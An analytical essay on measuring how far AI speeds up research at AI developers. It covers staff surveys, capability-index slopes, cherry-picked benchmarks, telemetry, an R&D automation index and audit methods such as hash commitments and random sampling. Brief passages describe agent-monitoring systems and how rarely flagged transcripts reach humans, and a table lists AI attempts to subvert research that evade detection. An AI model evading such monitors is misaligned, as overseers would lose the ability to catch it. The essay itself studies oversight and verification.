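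Some participants also didn't finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, leaving them out would make working without AI look faster than it was. METR therefore thinks the trial probably understated the speedup. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that recent models seem to speed up programmers materially, but we can't determine from the trial by how much.

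An outside analysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports the worry about missing tasks. It estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This suggests that the programmers had some idea of where AI would help, so the tasks they held back would probably have shown larger gains. It is also mildly encouraging about people's ability to judge their overall speedup, which depends partly on knowing which tasks AI helps with most.

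### Speed and value

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics, students and founders. The survey had one question about speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and three about value, meaning how much more useful work respondents did because they had AI. One of the value questions was how many copies of the respondent, without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them.

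The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the question. METR expected a gap, because people with AI also take on less important tasks. In its example, an academic spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week building a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI doesn't help with the other 36 hours. Without AI, the same work would have taken 156 hours, so she could truthfully report a speedup of 3.9x. But if the website is worth almost nothing, she produced slightly less value than in a normal week.

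Value seems much closer than speed to what we want to know about research acceleration, though it is harder to judge. METR designed two of its value questions to produce roughly equivalent answers, but the answers differed noticeably.

The median survey respondent recalled a value gain of 1.3x in March 2025, put it at 2x in March 2026, and predicted 2.5x for March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to what the programmers in the first trial believed at the time, when AI was slowing them down. The survey covered different people doing more varied work, so 1.3x may be right for them. But another year's experience doesn't seem to have made people doubt their impressions of early 2025.

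METR examined the seven respondents who claimed a gain of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work from two and was confident that both had exaggerated. It was suspicious of two more and lacked the information to judge another two. The seventh seemed to have AI agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected that the quantity of work had increased more than its value.

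Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI. METR's own staff, who responded at a much higher rate, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that its staff knew about the 2025 trial and corrected their estimates for it. They might also have overcorrected, or AI might help less with the work they do.

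### Anthropic's poll

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams. It asked them to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median estimate was about 4x.

The question was better than "How much faster are you?" because it set a clear no-AI baseline and was meant to exclude work that people took on only because AI had made it easy. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys may nonetheless have thought about all their current tasks, including that extra work, which would make their answers too high. "Output" is also ambiguous. A researcher who runs four times as many experiments has four times the output in one sense, even if the extra experiments are less promising.

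Anthropic says that many respondents may not have thought carefully about such subtleties, and cites METR's research as a reason to expect overestimates. If its staff overestimated by the same factor of 1.5 as METR's programmers, the true median would be about 2.7x. But nobody knows whether that factor applies to them. Kwa thinks inexperience with AI partly caused the error in the 2025 trial, which doesn't apply to Anthropic's staff. Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of using Cursor, but Anthropic's researchers have had far more practice.

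Kwa's model, which assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, offers another rough check. He reports that code per person at Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026 was 5.8 times its earlier level. If AI helped only with code, that implies about 2.4 times the research output. To reach 4x, AI would also have had to make researchers about 2.8 times as productive at everything else they do, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. This isn't impossible, but Anthropic itself says that Claude is still much weaker than people at choosing goals. The true figure could easily be above 2x and well below 4x.

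### Activity and finished work

Researchers can count what people produce instead of asking them how much faster they are. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 programmers. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average active programmer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

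A programmer there who remembered her old output perfectly might conclude that AI had made her twice as productive. But the raw figure also includes the effects of other changes at the company. He and his colleagues compared the change in each programmer's output after they started using AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

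Even this figure is uncertain. Two stricter methods put the average effect at 1.14 and 1.18 times, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think those methods are too strict, because they attribute the general rise in early 2026 to the time period instead of AI. Programmers who had used AI for nine months showed an effect of almost 2 times. So even a company with detailed records of who used AI and when could honestly report quite different figures, and its engineers had much less information on which to base their own estimates.

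AI also made more work for people other than the programmer using it. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the company coped mostly by handing reviews to AI, so the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. Adjusting for size, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review than others by the same programmer in the same month. A programmer who compares only her own hours with and without AI does not count this extra work for her colleagues.

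The extra pull requests seem to have been real work. They were larger than before, and more of them added features or fixed bugs. But He and colleagues warn that pull requests are only a proxy for productivity and that this company was an unusually favourable setting for AI.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub to see how much of the extra activity reached users. They compared each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active person from a year earlier. The gains shrank at almost every step from writing code to releasing software:

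| What they counted | Level after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%, but only the commit figure includes agents that work unattended. According to Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, the researchers didn't calculate these agents' effect on releases because the agents can't release software directly. Without them, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases.

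Demirer and colleagues think human work at the later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release, limits output. They also found more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in the total use of new apps.

An AI company might do better than this, since its researchers don't need to attract customers for every experiment, but it also has bottlenecks that app makers don't, such as limited compute. In either case, someone who spends her day writing code sees the measures at the top of the table every day and those at the bottom only occasionally. Her estimate could fairly describe what she sees and still be far too high for the work as a whole.

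### What a better survey could fix

Clearer questions can help with some of these problems. Asking about value, or about projects that people would have done anyway, should reduce the error from new tasks of little importance. METR recommends asking managers, or people who study productivity at the company, instead of relying on each person's view of their own work. Managers may be able to account for burdens on colleagues.

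Researchers estimating their speedup also need to know whether to count time spent waiting for the AI. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours by hand, and an agent finishes it in two hours with half an hour of her attention. She is 1.5 times as fast if waiting counts and 6 times as fast if it doesn't. Which figure is more useful depends on what she did with the other 90 minutes. In METR's first trial, programmers using AI spent about 4% of their time waiting for it and were also idle somewhat more often. By the second trial, some were working on other tasks while agents ran, and they found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. A survey could avoid this problem by asking about a whole month's work.

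Small samples are easier to fix. Anthropic's surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, so a few unusual answers could have changed the results a lot. A poll of 130 is much less sensitive to such answers. But a larger sample only reduces errors that differ from person to person. If all 130 respondents overestimate by half, adding 1,000 people who do the same won't make the average more accurate.

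Social pressure can produce this kind of shared error. Anthropic's researchers work for a company that sells the tool they are judging, and someone who reports no gain may worry about seeming slow to adapt. That worry has some basis, since He and colleagues mention that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools. Pressure can also lower estimates, as it may have done among METR's staff. Anonymity would help when people don't say what they privately believe, but not when they have adopted the beliefs of those around them.

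The hardest problem is that people have to imagine working without AI. One employee quoted in Anthropic's essay hadn't written any code for about five months, so they would have to guess how fast they would be at a job they no longer do. A better-worded question can clarify what to imagine, but people in that position would still lack the experience to draw on.

METR suggests that a future survey could have some respondents work without AI for a month. A company could order its staff to take part, which would avoid the refusals that spoiled METR's second trial. But a developer that believes AI has quadrupled its researchers' output would expect to lose three quarters of the participants' output for that month. The result might also overstate the speedup, because someone who suddenly loses AI in a company built around it may be slower than someone in a company that never had it.

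Repeating the survey with the same people, which METR also wants to do, would show whether their predictions match what they later report. But people who overestimate by half every year could still pass this test.

### Sincere but soft

Even an honest developer probably doesn't know its own speedup very precisely. If Anthropic had let an auditor inspect its poll, the auditor could have confirmed that 130 people answered and that their median estimate was 4x. The researchers' belief that their output had roughly quadrupled would then have been hard information. Whether it had quadrupled would still be soft information, because neither the auditor nor the researchers could observe the same work done without AI.

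Errors in researchers' estimates weaken two earlier reasons for believing a developer. The first was that a developer with a good figure will publish it, so silence suggests a bad one. But a careful developer might stay silent because it doesn't trust its staff's estimates, while a less careful one publishes them. The second was that penalties for lying keep claims close to the truth. But a company that sincerely reports its staff's mistaken estimates isn't lying, so the penalties do little to correct it.

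## Can progress visible from outside test a speedup claim?

Outsiders can't watch Anthropic's researchers at work, but they can test the models the company releases. If AI has made research much faster, better models should arrive sooner. Sam McCandlish seems to doubt that outsiders can learn much this way. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes a post in which he wrote that outsiders struggle to get a strong sense of the rate of progress because most research happens inside the companies.

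### How an index becomes a speedup

A single benchmark is a poor guide to the pace of progress, because it stops being informative once models score close to 100%. A capability index avoids this by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 37 of them, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

Epoch gives each model a capability $C$, and each benchmark a difficulty $D$ and a steepness $a$. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

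$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's steepness determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch chooses the values that best fit all the results at once. It can compare two models even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as enough other models were tested on both.

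To get a speedup from the index, we plot each record-setting model's score against its date, choose a break date, fit a straight line on either side of it, and divide the later slope by the earlier one. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra give these scores for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
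| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Between GPT-4 and o1 the score rose 16.5 points in 21 months, or 9.4 points a year. Between o1 and GPT-6 Astra it rose 24.7 points, also in 21 months, or 14.1 points a year. With the break at o1, progress was therefore 1.5 times as fast in the later period. (A proper fit would use every record-setting model and come with a margin of error.)

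The ratio depends on which models we choose and which edition of the data we use. Moving the break to GPT-5 raises it to 1.57, but also starting the baseline at o1 instead of GPT-4 lowers it to 1.36. In a later edition of Epoch's table, o1 is listed at 142.7, and that small revision alone would lower the original ratio from 1.5 to 1.44.

The break date matters much more when few models come after it. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview tried several break dates on the company's own version of the index. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, which came out less than three months later, growth rose from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, a ratio of about 4.3. The larger ratio depends almost entirely on one model, Mythos Preview.

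### Why a slope might get steeper

Even a well-measured ratio shows only that models began to improve faster. Suppose a company's score used to rise 10 points a year, half of it from extra computing power and half from better methods. If AI doubles the rate at which the company finds better methods, the score will rise 15 points a year, so the ratio will be only 1.5 even though research progress doubled. But the ratio will also be 1.5 if AI contributes nothing and the company doubles the contribution from computing power. Hiring many more researchers could have the same effect.

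A new technique can also make the slope steeper. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, with other models. Across three of its four measures, the best fit had reasoning models start higher and improve roughly two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also fitted well, so Epoch couldn't settle on a precise growth rate. It found no sign of acceleration on the fourth measure. Reasoning models arrived along with new training methods and more computing power per answer, which could explain faster progress even if people did all the research.

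Progress looks faster when it is compared with a slow period. Todd suggests that Anthropic had been behind on Epoch's index and may simply have caught up. A company that is behind can improve quickly for a while by adopting methods that already work elsewhere, but this doesn't mean its research has permanently sped up.

According to Infobae, METR warned that Anthropic's index may exaggerate real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check. Companies can train models on such tasks automatically, because a computer can tell whether the answer is right. Training them this way to choose a research direction is much harder. An index of checkable tasks could therefore rise quickly while models improved more slowly at the parts of research that limit the overall pace.

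Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models do better on software benchmarks, and worse on maths, than their general scores would suggest. An index with more software tests would therefore rate them higher. This wouldn't by itself change the ratio, because a constant advantage raises earlier and later scores by the same amount. But the gap in maths may be narrowing, and if it is, the slope depends on how many maths tests the index contains.

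### The ratios in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, often called the AECI, using internal benchmarks as well as public ones, so outsiders can't recalculate it. Todd's best guess is that it contains more coding and other long tasks than Epoch's. On Anthropic's index, Mythos Preview seemed to represent about six months of progress in two months. Outside estimates put Mythos Preview roughly on trend on Epoch's index, but they came from rescaling Anthropic's own scores, so they weren't an independent test.

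Anthropic regularly includes the index in its system cards. The card for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, has a section on the index's trajectory. According to Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, the Opus 5.5 card estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x in September 2026, and the Haiku 5.5 card put it at about 1.7x in October. The increase doesn't mean that research got faster by that much between the two cards, because new models lengthen the later line and can change its slope. METR's estimate was higher still, at 1.9x, because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released.

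Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) denies a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. The Opus 5.5 ratio doesn't contradict this denial, because the ratio includes faster progress from any cause. The card adds that external testing produced consistent findings, but METR (2026), one of the testers, wrote in its summary that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

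Anthropic was also cautious about the Mythos Preview result. It said it didn't know whether the steeper trend would continue, and it attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It had interviewed the people involved, but acknowledged that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public. Todd reached a similar conclusion by estimating productivity. He thought AI had perhaps made Anthropic's researchers 1.6 times as productive, which he translated into overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, far less than the tripling implied by six months of progress in two months.

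Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Anthropic placed it only about 1 point above the old trend line, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 didn't affect the ratio, because Anthropic fits its line only through models that set a new record. This is reasonable for measuring the best the company can do, but it means that one unusually large and expensive model can steepen the line while the company's ordinary models improve at the old rate. Todd mentions that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model.

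There is also little data. R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5* gives scores of 154.1 for Opus 4.7, 155.5 for Opus 4.8 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview, and notes that Anthropic used a small subset (n=11). It describes the differences as a few index points, not a generational leap.

### Models that outsiders can't test

A developer may use its best model internally for months before anyone else can try it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three models that Anthropic hadn't released when METR published its report on 5 November 2026. One had finished training in July. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone would support the view that there was one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace, but that the internal models rule this out.

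A constant delay wouldn't matter much, since outsiders would see the same rate of progress a few months late, but a changing delay distorts the rate they see. Suppose a company's internal score used to rise 10 points a year and now rises 20, but over the past year the delay before release has grown from two months to five. In those twelve months the public has seen only nine months of internal progress, or 15 points. Progress is actually 2 times as fast as before, but outsiders will calculate 1.5. If the delay had shrunk from five months to two, they would have seen 25 points and calculated 2.5.

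A company can look slower by holding models back for safety testing, or faster by releasing a backlog of finished models before a share sale, without changing its research. Dating models by the end of training would solve this problem, but outsiders usually don't know that date.

### Other signs

Release intervals are the easiest thing to observe. By the dates in Maier's *Both Columns, One Vendor* (2026), 42 days passed between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, 57 between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and 60 between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The intervals got longer while Anthropic's index implied faster progress. The index rose only 1.4 points over the 42-day interval, or about 12 points a year, which is close to the company's old rate.

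A developer can shorten the intervals between its releases by splitting one improvement across two releases or rushing out a fix. Maier notes that users had complained about both Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 before their successors appeared. The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Haiku 5.5, its third AI model in a month* reports that Anthropic also released three models in about a month ahead of its planned share sale. But they were different-sized models from one family.

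The cost of a fixed capability is more informative. If researchers find better methods, the same quality of work should become cheaper, and an outsider can run the same tests every few months and record the cost. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model matches Claude Fable 5.1 on most tasks and costs 40% less to run than Opus 5. The company also claims that Haiku 5.5 costs about 75% less than Haiku 4.5, and it cut the listed price of shorter requests by 90%.

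But a developer's prices can fall without its methods improving. It can accept a lower profit on each request to win customers, and it also benefits when chips get cheaper. Todd puts the usual fall in the price of computing power at around 30% a year. If the price of a fixed task fell by 60% in a year, then after allowing for cheaper computing, better methods and thinner margins would have to explain a fall of about 43%. Savings in running a model may also be poor evidence about the research needed to build the next one. Maier points out that the seller of a hosted model can change its quality through a setting customers can't see, so a tester would have to check that the model's capability had stayed fixed.

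Hiring is harder to interpret, because faster research could push it either way. A company whose models can do a junior researcher's job might stop hiring junior researchers. Todd describes an internal survey of 18 people at Anthropic, in which one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four more gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. If they were right, Anthropic should eventually advertise fewer of these jobs. But a company whose researchers have become more productive might want more of them. A company could also cut vacancies to save money, or use contractors who don't appear in its headcount.

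Large purchases of computing power show that a company expects to use a lot of it, but not how. The chips might run experiments, train a larger model or serve paying customers. Todd reports that computing prices had risen 30% in four months, after years of decline. He thinks this could be an early sign of AI workers becoming valuable enough to push up the price of chips, or a temporary effect of popular coding products. A company that wanted its research to look fast could announce a huge long-term contract and use little of the capacity for research.

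Todd's preferred outside measure is revenue, because demand from paying customers is hard to fake. But the combined revenue of several companies can appear to accelerate even when no company's own growth has sped up. Suppose one company earns 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second, only because the faster-growing company has become a larger share of the total. Todd warns that something like this may explain the combined growth of OpenAI and Anthropic.

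### The best of ten measures

With so many signs available, a developer can wait for the results and publish whichever looks best. Suppose it has ten independent measures of its progress, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Their average should be 0.5. The best of them is below $x$ only if all ten are, which has probability $x^{10}$, so its expected value is

$$\int_0^1 (1-x^{10})\,dx = \frac{10}{11} \approx 0.91$$

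If 0 stands for no speedup and 1 for a threefold speedup, the company will on average publish a 2.8-fold speedup when its ten measures average a twofold speedup. The published figure is accurate, so an auditor who checked only that figure would approve it.

Outsiders who knew there were ten measures could correct for this, since the other nine should average about half the published one. But outsiders rarely know how many measures a company looked at. Real measures also tend to rise and fall together, which makes the exaggeration smaller than in this example and harder to estimate.

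Meta's Llama 4 is a well-known case of a company choosing which result to present. In *The Llama 4 herd*, published in April 2025, Meta reported that Llama 4 Maverick scored 1417 on LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by asking visitors which of two answers they prefer. Meta said there that the score came from an "experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download. LMArena said afterwards that Meta should have made it clearer that the model had been customised to appeal to human preferences. The downloadable version later ranked far lower.

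Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the release. They argue that developers' rankings are inflated when they can test many variants and publish only the best score. On the scale above, the best of 27 would average 0.96. This doesn't prove that Meta picked its version that way, and LMArena disputed some of the paper's claims. When Epoch repeated the GPQA Diamond test, its result matched Maverick's published score within the margin of error. So a company can report one benchmark fairly and another misleadingly for the same model.

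The remedy is to choose the measure before the results are in. A developer could announce in January which index and benchmarks it will use, which models will count (including unreleased ones), how it will date them and where the baseline ends. It would then have to publish the ratio in December, whatever it turned out to be. Anthropic's repeated use of one index partly achieves this, because people would notice if it dropped the index after a bad result. They would be much less likely to notice if it changed the private benchmarks in the index.

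## Can a developer's internal records serve as hard evidence?

A developer's own systems would usually record a change like that. They also produce telemetry, meaning automatic records such as code commits, agent logs and computing use. Telemetry has a big advantage over a staff survey because nobody has to remember last year or imagine working without AI. An auditor could also check it, but this would only confirm that certain work took place. The developer would still have to show how that work supports a claim about speed.

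### What each kind of record can prove

| Record | What it can prove | What it can't prove | How a developer could inflate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code commits and reviews | A model wrote certain lines, and a person or another model approved them | The research needed those lines | Split changes into smaller ones, or merge code that nobody uses |
| Agent transcripts | What someone asked for and what the agent did | How long a person would have taken, or whether anyone would have bothered | Set agents to trivial jobs, or several agents to the same job |
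| Experiments launched | How many ran, when, and who or what started them | Anyone learned something from them | Run many small variations of one experiment |
| Computing time by purpose | How much capacity went to agents, experiments, training and customers | The agents used it well | Label ordinary work as research |
| Human overrides | When people stopped, corrected or rejected an agent's work | The rest of the work was good | Check less, so that overrides become rare |

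Small choices about what to count can change these figures a lot. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August, agents were working six hours for every hour worked by the employees who directed them. According to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, these hours are time spent computing and using tools, which is not proof of useful work. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* adds that agents spend about 80% of each session waiting for a person. If the six hours exclude that waiting, Anthropic could have counted whole sessions and reported a ratio of about 30 to 1 for the same work.

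Wilmers and colleagues also followed individual employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This is better evidence than a company-wide total, which can rise because the company hired different people. But nobody assigned the tools at random, and employees may have adopted them when they had a project suited to AI.

Some of the logged activity is also overhead from using AI. Business Today reports that setting up, directing and supervising AI systems grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Code commits by managers also doubled, but a commit log doesn't record what the managers stopped doing to make time for coding.

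Overrides are hard to interpret because people can only correct what they look at. Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. The company's automatic monitor screens every action by its research and engineering agents. In August it blocked more than 21,000 of over a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews transcripts afterwards. Mint reports that it flags about 100,000 a week and passes about 50 to people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one or two per 1,000, so people see roughly one in every one to two million transcripts this way.

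These systems detect dangerous behaviour, so they provide little evidence of how often a researcher rejects an agent's experiment as pointless. A log of such rejections would be more useful, but a falling number could mean either that agents were making fewer mistakes or that people had stopped checking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that its coding agent, Claude Code, was working on its own for longer, which could have either explanation.

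One remedy is to compare records that different systems made. In another study of Claude Code, Anthropic used a model to classify the work in each session from its transcript. The model classified 25% of sessions as writing code and 26% as fixing it. Anthropic then compared the results with automatic telemetry, such as whether the session had added any lines of code. If a session is classified as writing code but the telemetry shows no new lines, the classification should be checked. To inflate both records, a developer would have to make an agent actually write code, though the code wouldn't have to be useful.

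Computing time is probably the hardest of these records to invent, because chips are expensive and someone has to pay for them. It is easier to dispute how a developer labels what the computing was for. Anthropic said that in a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of its computing for AI research, and 12% of the computing for research that AI carried out. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that the company counted computing as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. Counting it as safety work would have raised the safety figures with no change in the computing itself. The sample week may also have been unusual.

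### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

The most ambitious use of internal records so far is the R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic published as a prototype in September 2026. The company examined Slack messages and other internal documents to judge how much of each piece of AI research Claude had done, using Epoch AI's scale from AL0 to AL5. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, decide what to do, and build, test and deploy a solution, all without people.

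By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August and led or collaborated on more than 90%. It did none at AL5. The share it led was under 1% in February and, according to Soni, 1% in March, so nearly all of the rise happened in five months.

The index has some strengths. It covers research as a whole, not only code, and uses a scale that an outside organisation wrote. Anthropic plans to publish it regularly, and other developers could publish comparable figures. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also says that the outside evaluators Anthropic plans to embed will monitor metrics like this one.

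Its most obvious weakness is that Anthropic used its own models as raters. Business Today reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A rater might be too generous to Claude, but the low figure for February limits how much of the rise this can explain. If the rater wrongly promoted 5% of collaborative work to AL4, it would have put Claude's share at about 5% in February, but it found less than 1%. Wrong promotions therefore probably account for only a small part of the 26%, unless Anthropic changed the rater's model or instructions between the two months or there were many more borderline cases in August.

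The documents may also favour Claude. Agents log their work extensively, as Chan and colleagues point out, while a researcher who solves a problem on a walk leaves no record. A rater that reads only written records may miss some of the most important human contributions. Anthropic could test for both problems by asking researchers to rate a random sample of their own projects without seeing the model's answers, and publishing how often their ratings differed from the model's.

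The share at AL4 can jump even when the amount of human intervention changes little. Suppose researchers stepped in six times during a typical task in February and four times in August, and the rater counts a task as AI-led if researchers step in no more than five times. Claude's share could go from near zero to near 100%, even though researchers still step in two thirds as often as before. Publishing the share at every level, or the average number of interventions, would make this easier to spot.

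The result also depends on how one divides and weights the work. A team might finish 100 tasks in a month, with Claude leading 26 that would each take a person one hour and people leading 74 that take ten hours each. Claude then leads 26% of the work by number of tasks, but 3.4% by hours. If the team gives its agents 100 more small tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude's share by number rises to 63%, even though the research that already mattered to the team continues at the same pace.

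Even with perfect ratings and sensible weights, we couldn't calculate a speedup from the index, because it describes the work Anthropic does today, not how its researchers spent their time before AI. If the tasks that Claude leads used to take 26% of researchers' time and now took none, the work as a whole would be 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. But tasks at AL3 may have sped up as well, and supervising the tasks at AL4 takes time. The true speedup could easily be above or below 1.35.

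Chan and colleagues warn that an automation index could be very high while research speeds up only a little, if a single remaining task, such as choosing the research direction, is a bottleneck. If AI later took over that task, progress might speed up dramatically while the index rose by only a few points.

### Fourteen things a developer could measure

Since no single measure is enough, Chan and colleagues propose 14 and recommend using them together. Five come from experiments, such as comparing AI systems, people and mixed teams on the same research tasks, or working out how much less computing a fixed level of performance needs each year. Two come from surveys, one about staff productivity and the other about AI's part in major decisions. The other seven rest mainly on records, though someone often has to classify what is in them:

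| Record | How feasible it is to collect | How sensitive it is | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate | New company priorities |
| Defects in AI-generated work | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Better or worse checking |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Systems that evade detection |
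| Number and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Funding and the job market |
| Computing use by purpose | Moderate to high | High | Demand from customers |
| Computing's share of R&D spending | High | Moderate | The price of chips |
| What AI systems may do without approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Staff who ignore the written rules |

Records of how researchers spend their time are especially relevant to a speedup claim, because they could replace the guess that coding used to take half the week. Chan and colleagues suggest software that monitors a researcher's screen and uses AI to sort the activity into categories. This raises privacy concerns, and the software can't detect when someone is thinking. It also can't measure the original split unless it was running before AI changed the work. A developer that installs it now can only track changes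 from now on.

Computing's share of spending is much easier to collect, since companies already keep accounts for budgets and tax. The share should rise if AI is replacing human work, but it can also rise because computing gets more expensive. If a laboratory spends 60 on computing and 40 on everything else, and the price of computing goes up by 30%, the share rises from 60% to 66% with no new automation.

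The most revealing records tend to be the most confidential. A competitor could use data on computing use to learn how many chips a developer has and how well it uses them, and Chan and colleagues note that in 2024 many companies stopped disclosing how much computing their main training runs used. Staff surveys are among the easiest and least sensitive measures, but they produce the soft estimates that telemetry is supposed to improve on. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for some sensitive figures, perhaps publishing only industry totals.

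Outsiders may struggle to verify the data a company collects about itself. Independent groups could corroborate the figures, or the company could hire such a group to collect the data by a standard procedure.

### What makes a record hard

A record is hard information when someone can check where it came from, whether the set it belongs to is complete, and whether anyone has altered it.

A record's origin, or provenance, is often its weakest point as evidence for claims about AI. If an editing tool labels each line as AI-written when a model writes it, an auditor can test the tool and then rely on the labels. If a company instead works out months later which lines probably came from a model, the auditor also has to judge the company's reasoning. The company behind the Cursor editor has proposed a standard for such labels. Some lines will remain doubtful either way, because a person rewrote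 half of what the model produced.

Checking log entries against the real code can reveal invented entries but not missing ones. To find missing entries, an auditor has to start outside the log, for example by picking some experiments from the bills for computing time, or some code from the finished product, and seeing whether each appears in the log. This check matters most if the developer wants to make its research look slow.

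### Fixing the records in time

A developer can show that it hasn't edited its records without publishing them. It would publish a short fingerprint of the records, which commits it to their contents:

1. At the end of each day, the developer exports that day's records and numbers them.
2. It adds a random string to each record and puts the result through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a fingerprint of 64 characters. If anyone changes a single comma, the fingerprint comes out completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to make another record with the same one. The random string stops outsiders from guessing a short record and testing the guess.
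3. It combines the fingerprints in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until only one fingerprint is left.
4. It publishes this last fingerprint and the number of records somewhere it can't change them later, such as a newspaper or an independent timestamping service.
5. Months later, an auditor asks for a record by its number. The developer hands over the record, its random string and the other fingerprints that the auditor needs to repeat the calculation. For a day with a million records, that is only about 20 fingerprints.
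6. If the auditor arrives at the published fingerprint, the record is the same as it was on the day of publication.

A developer could publish the fingerprint without helping rivals, because it reveals nothing useful about the research. The same method would work for the private benchmarks in a capability index. A developer could publish fingerprints of the benchmarks in January, and an auditor could confirm in December that it hadn't swapped any.

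### Checking a sample

An auditor who can't read every record can still learn a lot from a few dozen, as long as chance decides which ones. Suppose 5% of the records in a log are wrong. A record drawn at random is correct with probability 0.95, so the probability that all $n$ records in a sample are correct is about $0.95^n$. With 59 records,

$$1 - 0.95^{59} \approx 0.95$$

If 5% of the records are wrong, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. An auditor who finds none in such a sample can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the records are wrong. The size of the log hardly matters, so 59 is enough for 41,000 code changes or 41 million. To reach the same confidence that fewer than 1% are wrong, she would need to check 299.

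The developer has to publish its fingerprint before anyone knows which records the auditor will ask for. Otherwise it could alter only those records. The developer and auditor could agree to pick the records using numbers from a public lottery held after publication, so that neither controls the choice.

A random sample of records can easily miss one huge error. Suppose 40,999 code changes average 25 lines each, or about a million lines in total, and one more change adds another million lines of useless code. A random sample of 59 changes has only about one chance in 700 of including the useless one. If the developer's claim is about lines, the auditor should sample 59 random lines rather than changes. About half would come from the useless change, so she would almost certainly notice it.

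### What this leaves open

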